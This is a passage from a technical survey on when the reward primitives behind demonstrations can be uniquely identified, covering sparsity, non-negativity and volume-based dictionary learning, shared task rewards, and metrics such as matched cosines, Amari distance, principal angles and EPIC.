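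Squared penalties also distort the total rewards. With squared error and equal penalties on both factors, the solution that Steck and colleagues give lowers every singular value by λ, stopping at zero. In our example, λ = 2 would eliminate the second axis, and the learner would find only one primitive.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses the principal axes of preference data as basic rewards for language models. For one model this gives 4,096 perpendicular directions, and any preference that is linear in the model's internal representation is a weighted sum of them. It is also a weighted sum of any other 4,096 linearly independent directions, so the decomposition doesn't show that people's preferences consist of these particular ones.

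When they need interpretable axes, Eldagla and colleagues take the principal axes of the differences between users and then apply varimax, a rotation that gives each axis a few large entries and makes the rest close to zero. The result no longer depends on the basis in which training happened to end, but it relies on the assumption that a meaningful primitive involves only a few things.

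## When do sparsity, non-negativity or labels determine the primitives?

Like varimax, any method that rules out mixing has to assume something about the primitives or their weights. An assumption determines the primitives if every change of basis M consistent with it only rescales or reorders them. Sparsity, non-negativity and labels can each determine the primitives, but only with suitable demonstrations. We again suppose that the learner knows the total rewards exactly and that no primitive is a weighted sum of the others, though we relax the second assumption below.

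### Demonstrations that use few primitives

Suppose each demonstration uses at most k of the K primitives, so every column of A contains at least K − k zeros. With K = 2 and k = 1, every demonstration is pure, so the total rewards lie on two lines through the origin. These lines give the primitives, and one demonstration on each line is enough to find them.

This fails if the learner is wrong about k. Our original demonstrations both mix home and water, but their total rewards, (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1), also lie on two lines through the origin. A learner who assumes that the demonstrations are pure will take these total rewards as the primitives. Choosing the primitives that need the fewest non-zero weights leads to the same mistake, because the false primitives need two and the true ones need four. Any K demonstrations with linearly independent total rewards can serve as their own primitives,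 so sparsity can't identify K primitives from K mixed demonstrations. Even after we add demonstrations with total rewards (4, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the true primitives need seven non-zero weights and the false ones need only six.

Sparsity is more useful when there are three primitives and each demonstration uses at most two. Say the agent also has a primitive that rewards being in the meadow. The total rewards now span three dimensions, but each lies in a plane spanned by two of the primitives. There are three such planes, and any two of them meet in a line along the primitive they share. So the learner has to find three planes that together contain all the total rewards.

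Cohen and Gillis draw this case in two dimensions by scaling each vector so that its entries sum to one. The planes become lines, the primitives become the corners of a triangle, and the demonstrations become points on its sides or their extensions. A second triangle can be drawn across the first so that the three lines through its sides cross the first triangle's three lines at nine points. If the demonstrations sit at these points, each one is a combination of two primitives from either triangle. This example refuted an earlier theorem by Georgiev and colleagues, which implied that three demonstrations on each line were always enough to determine the primitives.

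Random demonstrations would almost never form this pattern, and a fourth demonstration on one of the lines rules it out for that line. Any other line crosses that line only once, so three other lines can cover at most three of the four points. Once the learner knows this line, three further points on the second line are enough to determine it, and two are enough for the third.

Cohen and Gillis extend the counting argument to any number of primitives. For each primitive, there must be a set of at least

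⌊K(K − 2)/(K − k)⌋ + 1

demonstrations that leave it out, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Any K − 1 demonstrations in the set must also have linearly independent total rewards. The primitives are then unique up to size, sign and order.

The proof starts with n such demonstrations that all leave out the same primitive. They span a space of K − 1 dimensions. Leaving out each primitive of a rival dictionary gives K rival spaces, also of K − 1 dimensions. If none of these equals the original space, each contains at most K − 2 of the demonstrations, because K − 1 independent ones would make the two spaces equal. But every demonstration leaves out at least K − k rival primitives, so it lies in at least K − k rival spaces. Counting across all the rival spaces then gives n(K − k) ≤ K(K − 2). The theorem requires one more demonstration than this allows, so one of the rival spaces must equal the original.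 Repeating the argument for each omitted primitive shows that the two dictionaries share all K spaces, and each primitive lies where K − 1 of them meet.

### Would sparsity have solved the toy problem?

In Mangin and Oudeyer's toy problem, each demonstration used two or three of six primitives, which allows 35 combinations (15 pairs and 20 triples). With K = 6 and k = 3, the formula requires, for each primitive, nine demonstrations that leave it out. If all combinations are equally likely, 20 of the 35 leave out any given primitive, or about 114 of the 200 demonstrations.

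The independence condition is also easy to meet. Ten triples leave out any given primitive, and nine demonstrations that each use a different one of these ten satisfy the condition if the weights come from a continuous distribution. Each triple should occur between five and six times in 200 demonstrations. Sparsity would therefore almost certainly have determined the six primitives, and 18 well-chosen demonstrations could have been enough.

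Mangin and Oudeyer don't say how they drew the weights. This could matter because some sets of demonstrations would be linearly dependent if every active primitive had a weight of 1. For example, g₁ + g₂ + g₅ and g₃ + g₄ + g₅ have the same sum as g₂ + g₃ + g₅ and g₁ + g₄ + g₅. A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes exact total costs, but each trajectory provided information about its cost function only near its path. The algorithm also didn't look for sparse weights, so nothing in it favored the true dictionary.

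Neither an unknown temperature nor the map that removes shaping changes which weights are zero, so sparse weights are compatible with what can be inferred from behaviour. It is less clear that real people's weights contain zeros. A driver may care a little about tolls on every trip, which would make the weight on tolls small but not zero.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can rarely verify such assumptions in practice. A learner can partly check the sparsity assumption. Once it has found a sparse factorisation, it can test whether the factorisation meets the theorem's conditions, and if so, no other equally sparse factorisation with K primitives exists. Finding a sparse factorisation is also some evidence for sparsity when there are many demonstrations, because dense mixtures don't generally have sparse factorisations. For instance,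 the four total rewards above lie on four different lines, so no two primitives could make all four demonstrations pure.

Finding the factorisation is the hard part. Cohen and Gillis describe a method that checks sets of demonstrations until it finds every space. For the toy problem, it might have to check about 10¹⁵ sets of nine demonstrations.

### More primitives than features

Sparsity can let a learner identify more primitives than there are dimensions in their span. For example, (4, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1) all lie in the same plane. If every demonstration uses only one primitive, the total rewards fall on three lines, and the learner can read off all three primitives. If demonstrations may use two primitives, any two of the three can produce any total reward in the plane, so the total rewards no longer form lines that reveal the primitives.

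The usual requirement is the spark condition, under which two different sets of weights, each with at most k non-zero entries, never produce the same total reward. Equivalently, any 2k primitives must be linearly independent. If there are at least 2k primitives, this requires at least 2k features.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) gave an early theorem for this case in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. The theorem assumes the spark condition, at least k + 1 demonstrations for every possible set of k primitives, and no coincidences in which k + 1 demonstrations from different sets span only k dimensions. Cohen and Gillis object that excluding these coincidences comes close to assuming uniqueness.

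*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) avoids this assumption by requiring more data. Let C(K, k) be the number of ways to choose k primitives from K. The proof uses k·C(K, k) demonstrations for each set of k primitives, with any k of these demonstrations linearly independent. A rival dictionary also has only C(K, k) sets of k primitives, so one of its sets must represent at least k of these demonstrations. Those k demonstrations span the same space as the original set, so each space spanned by an original set is also spanned by a rival set. Hillar and Sommer then prove that the individual primitives must match. If the weights are random, k + 1 demonstrations per set are enough with probability one.

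*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that the demonstrations don't have to cover every set of primitives. For example, we can arrange six primitives in a circle and use only the six sets of three neighbours. The table compares the requirements for six primitives with three active at a time.

| Result | Demonstrations | How they must be distributed |
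|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Gillis | at least 18 | 9 without each primitive |
| Aharon and colleagues | 80 | 4 for each of 20 triples |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | 246 | 41 for each of 6 triples |
| Hillar and Sommer | 1,200 | 60 for each of 20 triples |

The smallest number applies only when the primitives are linearly independent, as they presumably are in the toy problem, which has 25 features. The toy data would probably not have met even the requirement of 80, because we expect three or four of the 20 triples to occur fewer than four times.

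With their larger number, Garfinkle and Hillar can allow for errors. If a sparse dictionary reproduces every total reward to within a small enough ε, its primitives differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε, after rescaling and reordering. Their result also covers learners who assume too many primitives. In the circular arrangement, which has six primitives, a learner who assumes seven is still guaranteed to recover four of the true ones, given enough demonstrations. A learner who assumes eight is guaranteed to recover only two, and one who assumes nine has no guarantee.

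### Primitives that reward few places

We can also look for zeros in the dictionary instead of the weights. This works in the running example with only the two original demonstrations. Every candidate primitive has the form (x, y, y). Only multiples of (1, 0, 0) have two zeros and only multiples of (0, 1, 1) have exactly one, so the sparsest dictionary is the true one.

Cohen and Gillis's theorem also covers this case if we swap the roles of places and demonstrations. Each place must then receive rewards from at most k primitives, and each primitive must be zero at enough places. These conditions may be easier to satisfy when the learner has few demonstrations but a large map.

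But many plausible primitives are not sparse. A primitive that rewards being close to home gives almost every place a different value. Behaviour also does not determine each primitive's offset or shaping, and changing either can turn zeros into other numbers. In the running example, we get the zeros only because we set the meadow's reward to zero.

Zheng and colleagues apply this kind of sparsity to hidden factors that affect observations nonlinearly. They prove that a learner can separate factors that affect two groups of observations from those that affect only one, even when it can't recover every factor.

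### Minimising the absolute weights

Searching for the weights with the most zeros is difficult, so most algorithms instead minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values (ℓ1 minimisation). Like a squared penalty on the weights, this requires primitives of fixed length. ℓ1 minimisation also selects the wrong dictionary in the running example, because with unit-length primitives the true dictionary has a sum of 16.2, while using the two total rewards as primitives gives a smaller sum of 13.0.

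Pure demonstrations can help if they have enough weight. Suppose we tilt the water primitive slightly towards home. It then supplies some of the home reward, so the mixed demonstrations need a little less of the home primitive, which lowers their sum. But in a demonstration of water alone, the home weight must fall from zero to a negative value to cancel the tilt, which raises the sum. The true dictionary is a local minimum if the total water weight is greater in demonstrations without home than in those with home, and the same is true with water and home swapped. Our two mixed demonstrations have a total weight of 3 on each primitive, so we would have to add a pure demonstration of each with a weight greater than 3.

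This calculation assumes that all weights are positive. If half the mixed demonstrations had home and water weights of opposite sign, the gains and losses from the tilt would roughly cancel, and much less pure data would be enough. The standard theorems rely on this. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, draw the non-zero weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. They give a condition that is sufficient and almost necessary for the true dictionary to be a local minimum. For two primitives that are each active with probability p, it comes to

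|μ| < 1 − p

where μ is the dot product of the unit-length primitives. In one of Wu and Yu's examples, μ is 0.7 and p is 0.2, so the condition holds although the primitives are very similar and some demonstrations mix them.

With more primitives, the result allows up to roughly 1/μ² of them to be active at once, where μ is now the largest absolute dot product. The earlier result in *Dictionary Identification* applied this limit to the total number of primitives, which is much stricter. The number of demonstrations only has to grow like K log K.

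*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, but another dictionary has a lower sum. It also gives conditions under which the true dictionary is the only sharp local minimum, meaning the only one from which the sum rises at least in proportion to distance in every direction. Under those conditions, an algorithm could recognise the true dictionary even if another has a lower sum.

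### Minimising the volume of the dictionary

In *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, Hu and Huang (2023) changed the objective to obtain a guarantee about the best solution overall. Their method minimises the volume of the dictionary while limiting the sum of each primitive's absolute weights across all demonstrations to 1. For two primitives, the volume is the area of the parallelogram they span, which shrinks when they become shorter or more alike.

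Scale the true weights so that each primitive's absolute weights sum to 1, and let ãᵢ be the resulting column for demonstration i. The guarantee holds if

Σᵢ |v · ãᵢ| ≥ ‖v‖

for every vector v, with equality only when v has at most one non-zero entry. Hu and Huang call such weights sufficiently scattered. Sparse weights help to meet the condition because the entries of v can cancel within v · ãᵢ only when a demonstration uses several primitives.

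Our two mixed demonstrations do not meet this condition. For v = (1, −1), the left side is ⅔ and the right side is 1.41. The method would return the two total rewards as primitives, with an area of 17.0, instead of the true primitives, with an area of 50.9. If we add a pure demonstration of each primitive with a weight of 5, the condition holds and the method recovers the true primitives. With a weight of 4, the condition fails, although the true dictionary is already a local minimum for ℓ1 minimisation.

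Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the approach to cases with more primitives than features. They minimise a combination of the absolute weights and the logarithm of the volume, and require a stronger scattering condition. With sparse, normally distributed weights, the required number of demonstrations is a constant times (K²/F) log(K²/F).

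Poe and colleagues extend it to a system that also moves by itself in an unknown way, as a boat drifts on a current while someone steers. The observer has to infer the drift, the directions of the pushes and their timing. If the pushes are sparse and satisfy a still stronger condition, minimising the volume recovers all three, up to the size, sign and order of the pushes. They also show that minimising the volume is the maximum-likelihood method when the pushes follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero with a sharp peak there.

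Weights centred on zero are plausible when some demonstrators seek what others avoid, but less so when the primitives are goals that everyone shares to different degrees. In that case, the signs of the weights are useful information.

### Non-negative rewards and weights

Suppose that neither the rewards nor the weights can be negative. In the running example, we can describe each candidate primitive by the ratio of its home reward to its water reward. The total rewards have ratios of 2 and 8. Non-negative weights can only produce ratios between those of the two primitives, so one primitive must have a ratio of at least 8 and the other a ratio of at most 2. This excludes many dictionaries but still allows others besides the true primitives, whose ratios are infinity and zero.

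If we add the pure demonstrations (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the primitives' ratios must range from zero to infinity to explain them. Non-negative rewards allow no ratios outside that range, so the primitives are unique up to size and order. An almost pure demonstration nearly determines them. With a total reward of (4, 0.1, 0.1), for instance, the home primitive must have a ratio of at least 40.

The same reasoning works for any number of primitives if two conditions hold:

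- Each primitive has a pure demonstration, a property called separability.
- Each primitive has a place that it alone rewards.

Let DM and M⁻¹A be another non-negative factorisation. For each primitive k, the row of D for the place that only k rewards has a single non-zero entry, in column k. The same row of DM is a positive multiple of row k of M, so M has no negative entries. The same argument applied to the pure demonstrations shows that M⁻¹ has no negative entries either. A matrix and its inverse can both be non-negative only if the matrix has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so M can only rescale and reorder the primitives.

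Without the limit on the rewards, non-negative weights do not determine the primitives, even with pure demonstrations. We can replace the home primitive by (4, −1, −1) and keep (0, 1, 1) for water. The weights are still non-negative: (1, 3) and (2, 3) for the mixed demonstrations, and (1, 1) and (0, 1) for the pure ones. Here the home primitive penalises water, but the agent always puts enough weight on the water primitive to offset the penalty. We can widen the range of the primitives further in the same way, because non-negativity requires the range to include the pure demonstrations but not to end at them.

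The learner can avoid this by requiring that each of its own primitives appear alone in some demonstration. The primitives are then the total rewards that cannot be written as non-negative combinations of the others. This method is correct if every true primitive does appear alone. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer with no warning. From the total rewards (4, 2, 2), (8, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the learner would recover water correctly but mistake (8, 1, 1) for home.

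Non-negative rewards are hard to justify from behaviour because behaviour doesn't determine their offset. We can make every primitive non-negative by setting the reward of a reference place to zero, but only if that place is the worst one for every primitive. The meadow is such a place in our example. For a driver who dislikes steep roads and tolls, the reference would have to be a road that is both the steepest and has the highest toll. The cost functions in Mangin and Oudeyer's toy problem take both positive and negative values. Non-negative weights are easier to defend, and an unknown temperature doesn't affect their sign.

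### Weights that sum to one

If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe, two primitives can only produce total rewards on the line segment between them. In the running example, tripling the true primitives to meet this condition gives (12, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3).

But a longer segment also fits. The primitives (16, −1, −1) and (0, 3, 3) give the same total rewards with weights (¼, ¾) and (½, ½). If rewards can't be negative, the true segment is the longest that fits. The shortest runs from (4, 2, 2) to (8, 1, 1), and every segment in between fits the demonstrations equally well. The learner needs a further rule, such as choosing the shortest segment, and demonstrations for which that rule gives the right answer. For the shortest-segment rule with two primitives, this means pure demonstrations of each primitive.

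With three primitives, the learner can recover them without pure demonstrations if the mixtures are varied enough. The weights correspond to points in an equilateral triangle whose corners are the primitives. A rival dictionary is another triangle that contains the same points, and the natural rule is to choose the smallest. Suppose the convex hull of the points contains the circle inscribed in the true triangle. Every triangle containing that circle is at least as large as the true one, and only rotated copies of the true triangle are equally small. If each rotated copy leaves out at least one of the points, the true triangle is the unique answer. The same argument applies to the total rewards, because the dictionary changes all areas by the same factor.

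For example, suppose each pair of primitives appears in two demonstrations, with weights of (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾). These six demonstrations enclose the circle and determine the primitives, although none is pure. With weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they no longer enclose the circle, because the larger weight must be at least twice the smaller.

For any K, this version of the sufficiently scattered condition has two parts:

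- Non-negative combinations of the demonstrations' weights must include every vector x for which x₁ + … + x_K ≥ √(K − 1)·‖x‖.
- If we rotate or reflect the region of non-negative weights, the result must not contain all the demonstrations' weights unless it is the same region again.

The dictionary with the smallest volume is then the true one, up to order. If the rewards and weights are both non-negative and the rows of D are also sufficiently scattered, the learner doesn't need to minimise the volume.

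For real demonstrators, the difficulty is often the sum rather than the scattering, because people differ in how strongly they care overall.

### Known weights, labels and known primitives

The learner can also use information beyond the structure of the data. If it knows the weights A and they have full row rank, a change of basis M must satisfy M⁻¹A = A, so M must be the identity. This determines even the scale of the primitives, as in Mangin and Oudeyer's experiment with given weights.

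Labels that only name the active primitives are weaker, but they show where the zeros in A are. After a change of basis M, primitive k's weights are row k of M⁻¹A, which must be zero in every demonstration without label k. Primitive k's original weight is zero in these demonstrations, so the row is a weighted sum of the other primitives' weights, with coefficients from row k of M⁻¹. If these demonstrations' columns of A span K − 1 dimensions, the sum can be zero in all of them only if every off-diagonal entry in row k of M⁻¹ is zero. When the columns meet this condition for every primitive, the labels fix the order and only each primitive's scale and sign remain free.

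For each primitive, the learner therefore needs K − 1 suitable demonstrations that lack it. In the toy problem this would be five instead of nine, and ten well-chosen demonstrations could be enough in total, compared with 18 without labels.

If one primitive is present in every demonstration, labels don't uniquely determine the others. Suppose we label the demonstrations in the running example and add a demonstration of water alone. This determines the water primitive up to size. But no demonstration lacks water, so the home primitive could still be (4, 0, 0) or (4, −1, −1).

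In their dance study, *Learning to recognize parallel combinations of human motion primitives with linguistic descriptions*, Mangin and Oudeyer (2012) used labels more loosely. They added the labels to the motion data as extra rows and factorised everything together, with non-negative factors and 150 components. This encourages a component to combine a gesture with its name but doesn't require it. They caution that with too many components, the algorithm can represent motions and labels separately.

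A later experiment in *Learning Semantic Components from Subsymbolic Multimodal Perception* (Mangin and Oudeyer, 2013) replaced the labels with recordings of spoken sentences. The system had to discover the keywords and the gestures together, and some of its 50 components each specialised in one of the ten concepts. But each example contained only one gesture, so the experiment tested whether speech could serve as a label for a gesture, not whether it could be used to separate a mixture.

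Knowing some of the primitives does not determine the rest. If the learner knows five of the six, it can still add any multiple of those five to the sixth. This leaves six free parameters instead of 36: five for those multiples and one for the sixth primitive's scale. In the running example, a learner that knows the home primitive can't tell whether the other one is (0, 1, 1) or (4, 1, 1).

Mangin and Oudeyer propose learning the new primitive from what the known ones leave unexplained. This gives a unique answer if the learner uses least squares, because the unexplained part is then perpendicular to all the known primitives. But the new primitive may not be perpendicular to them. If it is (4, 1, 1), the learner will attribute its home reward to the home primitive and return (0, 1, 1). A demonstration that the learner knows to be free of the old primitives would prevent this mistake.

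### Statistically independent weights

Independent component analysis assumes that the weights vary independently from one demonstration to the next. If at most one primitive has normally distributed weights, the distribution of the total rewards determines the primitives up to size, sign and order. For example, if two primitives have weights uniform between −1 and 1, the pairs of weights fill a square, and the total rewards fill a parallelogram whose sides are parallel to the primitives. If both weights are normally distributed instead, the total rewards form an elliptical cloud, which has no sides from which to identify the primitives.

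Methods that assume independence don't require zeros or known signs, but independence is a much stronger condition than the lack of correlation that principal component analysis uses. *Dictionary Identification* notes that such results rely on asymptotic statistics, so they are exact only with unlimited data.

The toy problem violates independence slightly. If all 35 combinations are equally likely, each primitive is active in 15 of them, or 43%. Two independent primitives would be active together 18% of the time, but here each pair is active together in 5 of the 35 combinations, or 14%, because at most three primitives can be active at once. Weights that sum to one can't be independent either, unless they never vary. Real demonstrators' preferences are often correlated. For example, travellers on a tight budget may put more weight on cost and less on comfort.

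### A shared reward plus an individual one

Demonstrators who perform the same task in different styles call for a special kind of dictionary. Tennis players all want to win, but some prefer to attack at the net and others to wait for mistakes. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the total reward behind strategy i as

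R₀ + αᵢRᵢ

where R₀ is a task reward common to all strategies, Rᵢ is a reward specific to one strategy and αᵢ is its weight.

With N strategies there are N + 1 primitives, so the weights can't have full row rank, and the ambiguity is larger than a change of basis. For any function h, replacing R₀ with R₀ + h and each Rᵢ with Rᵢ − h/αᵢ leaves every total reward unchanged. Strategy labels don't prevent this because the task reward is present in every demonstration.

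Chen and colleagues penalise the size of the strategy rewards, which moves whatever the strategies have in common into the task reward. They justify this by assuming that experts put the task before their own style. If the penalty is squared and weights all places equally, the task reward is the average of the total rewards. For total rewards of (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1), the task reward is (6, 1½, 1½) and the strategy rewards are (−2, ½, ½) and (2, −½, −½).

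Their formula, however, uses the unsquared norm, which for a single number is its absolute value. This makes the shared reward a median rather than a mean. With two strategies, any value between the two total rewards is equally good, so the penalty reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks with known true rewards: balancing a pendulum on a cart, with 20 strategies, and moving a one-legged robot forward by hopping or crawling. They compared it with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that learns a single reward function. The table shows the correlations between learned and true rewards. For the strategy rewards, the standard method learned each strategy separately.

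| Reward | Chen and colleagues | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Task, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy, pendulum (average) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Strategy, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The task rewards are a strong result, especially for the pendulum. The pendulum strategies probably helped, since some leaned it left and others right, and such differences tend to cancel. The improvement in the pendulum's strategy rewards was only just statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.043).

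Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm three table tennis strokes from demonstrations by ten people. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, it hit 83% of the balls. The true rewards are unknown here, but the learned task reward was higher for successful returns than for the same recordings altered to look like failures.

The penalty finds what the sampled demonstrators have in common, which may not be the task. If all the players in the sample had learned from the same coach, the coach's habits would become part of the shared reward. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, a related approach, one person performs several tasks and the learner infers the preference that the tasks share. The learner knows each task's reward and weight in advance, so it can subtract the weighted task reward from the total, and no function can be shifted between the task reward and the shared preference.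 Chen and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for most applications, because the task reward is usually one of the things we want to learn.

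## How can a learned dictionary be compared with the true one?

To test whether a method recovers primitives, researchers usually invent a demonstrator whose primitives they know, run the method on its demonstrations and compare the learned dictionary with the true one. The comparison should ignore differences that don't matter, such as the order and scale of the primitives, but it should detect learned primitives that mix several true ones.

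Subtracting one dictionary from the other column by column doesn't work, because the learner may return the right primitives in a different order. Suppose the true primitives are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the learner returns them in the opposite order. The squared differences add up to 36, which is worse than the 18 a learner would get by returning only zeros.

Subtracting the learned dictionary from the true one is a sensible way to measure error only when the learner has no reason to change the order or signs of the dictionary's elements. Wu and Yu measured error this way in simulations where they started each search at the true dictionary to see whether the algorithm would stay there.

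### Matching the primitives

Much recent work on this problem concerns sparse autoencoders, neural networks that represent the internal activity of another network as a sparse weighted sum of learned directions called features. A sparse autoencoder is also a dictionary model, with features in place of primitive rewards.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual recipe. For every true primitive d and every learned primitive e, compute the absolute cosine

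|d · e| / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

which is 1 if one is a multiple of the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. Dividing by the lengths removes the primitives' sizes, and the absolute value removes their signs. Then pair each true primitive with a different learned one so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible. This removes the order.

Pairing needs some care. Take two true primitives in a plane, at angles of 0° and 50°, and two learned ones at 20° and −25°. Their absolute cosines are:

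| | Learned, 20° | Learned, −25° |
|---|---|---|
| True, 0° | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| True, 50° | 0.87 | 0.26 |

A greedy method first pairs the two primitives with the largest cosine, 0.94, which leaves a pair with a cosine of 0.26 and gives a mean of 0.60. The other pairing has a slightly lower cosine for the 0° primitive, but its mean is 0.89.

With two primitives we can try both pairings, but with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows only as K³. It first replaces each cosine with its shortfall from the largest cosine in its row. In the example, the shortfalls in the 20° and −25° columns are 0 and 0.03 for the 0° row, and 0 and 0.61 for the 50° row. Both zeros are in the 20° column, which can be paired with only one row. The algorithm then subtracts 0.03 from every entry in the −25° column. This doesn't change which pairing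 is best, because every pairing uses exactly one entry from that column. The 0° row now has a zero in both columns, so 0° can be paired with −25° and 50° with 20°. When the zeros don't yet allow a complete pairing, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

Some researchers skip the one-to-one pairing and match each true primitive to the most similar learned one. In the example this gives a mean of 0.90, but it uses the learned primitive at 20° twice and ignores the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer one-to-one matching for this reason, though they found little difference in practice. Their dictionaries had tens of thousands of features, whereas with six primitives, counting one twice could hide that another is missing.

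### Three scores for a matched dictionary

The mean matched cosine is the average cosine over the matched pairs, 0.89 in the example. Many papers call it the mean correlation coefficient. Because an average can hide a bad match, researchers also report the share of primitives whose cosine exceeds a threshold. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 are common but lenient, since 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37° and 0.7 allows up to 46°.

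The Amari distance, a standard score in independent component analysis, compares the two dictionaries without first matching their primitives. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports it alongside the mean correlation coefficient. The learned dictionary can be written as DP, where D is the true one and P is a K × K matrix. If the learner has only rescaled and reordered the primitives, each row and column of P has a single non-zero entry. The Amari distance measures how far P is from this form. For each row and each column, it divides the sum of the absolute entries by the largest one and subtracts 1. It then adds the 2K results and divides by 2K(K − 1), which gives a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means perfect recovery.

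The Amari distance depends on the scale of the primitives unless it is zero. For the learned dictionary (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1), it is 0.50 in the original units but 0.32 if we first scale all primitives to unit length. We should therefore normalise the primitives before computing it.

All three scores are affected by mixing of the primitives, but not by their size, sign or order. The table shows the scores for several learned dictionaries from earlier sections, with each primitive scaled to unit length, when the true primitives are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

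| Learned dictionary | Mean matched cosine | Cosine above 0.9 | Amari distance | Largest principal angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0° |
| (0.96, 0.20, 0.20) and (−0.28, 0.68, 0.68) | 0.96 | 2 of 2 | 0.30 | 0° |
| (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1) | 0.78 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0° |
| (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 1 of 2 | 0.32 | 0° |
| (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | 0.80 | 0 of 2 | – | 51° |

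The first four dictionaries explain the original two demonstrations perfectly, yet their mean matched cosines range from 0.67 to 1, so a low score doesn't mean that the learner has misunderstood the behaviour. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation either, since the singular axes in the second row score 0.96 even though one of them penalises home and neither true primitive penalises anything. The two measures can also rank dictionaries differently. The dictionary containing (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1) has a higher mean cosine than the one containing (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1), but a worse Amari distance.

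### Principal angles

The table's last column compares the spaces that the two dictionaries span, using their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. Each later angle, up to the Kth, is the smallest that can be formed using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. In practice, all K angles are computed at once. If the columns of Q and Q′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first and second spaces respectively, the singular values of QᵀQ′ are the cosines of the principal angles.

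A change of basis does not change the column space, so these angles stay the same. They are all zero for the first four dictionaries. The fifth comes from the case where the agent always gives water twice the weight of home. It reproduces the total reward (4, 2, 2), so its plane shares that direction with the true plane, but the angle between the two planes is 51°. This dictionary still has a higher mean matched cosine, 0.80, than two of the dictionaries that span the correct plane.

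Principal angles and matched cosines are both worth reporting. Small principal angles show that the learner can build the same total rewards as the true dictionary, but not which primitives it builds them from. If the angles are small and the matched cosines are low, the learner has mixed the primitives. If the angles are large, a change of basis can't be the only problem.

Weights can be compared in a similar way. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) suggests predicting the true weights from the learned ones by linear regression. The share of variance explained, R², is 1 whenever the two sets of weights differ only by an invertible matrix. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) also uses R² to judge subspaces, and it uses matched correlations to judge single components.

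### Comparing the weights as well

The mean correlation coefficient was originally a score for weights. To compute it, one correlates each true primitive's weights with each learned primitive's weights across the data, then matches as before. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows a weakness of this version using three sets of weights. Suppose the learner recovers the first set perfectly, but adds half of the third to the second and half of the second to the third. Although the mixing is the same in both cases, the paper's formula gives a score of 0.93 if the second and third sets are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. A score based on weights therefore overstates how well the learner has done when demonstrators who care about one goal also tend to care about another.

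Scores based only on the dictionary don't measure errors in the weights. The dictionary (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) contains the home primitive exactly, so the cosine between the learned and true home primitives is 1. But the learned weights on home are (−1, 1) instead of (1, 2).

One remedy is to compare contributions, meaning each primitive multiplied by its weights. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, does this for sparse autoencoders. For primitives of unit length, the squared difference between two contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

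1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the primitives, ρ is the cosine between their rows of weights, and r is the length of the second row of weights divided by that of the first. For the two home primitives, c is 1, ρ is 0.32 and r is 0.63, which gives an error of 1.0. The learner would have got the same error by leaving home out altogether. Rescaling a primitive and its weights doesn't affect this measure, and neither does flipping both their signs.

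### Rewards that differ only by shaping

The cosine between two reward functions can be misleading even when there is only one primitive. In the earlier shaping example, a reward of 4 for being at home was equivalent to a reward of 2 for choosing to go home or stay there. But if we list each function's rewards for all 16 combinations of starting place and destination, the cosine between the two lists is only 0.25.

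Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that avoids this, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It starts by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from distributions the analyst chooses. A potential Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward from s by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The term with s′ cancels Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. With uniform distributions, both home rewards become 1.5 for moving to home and −0.5 for moving anywhere else.

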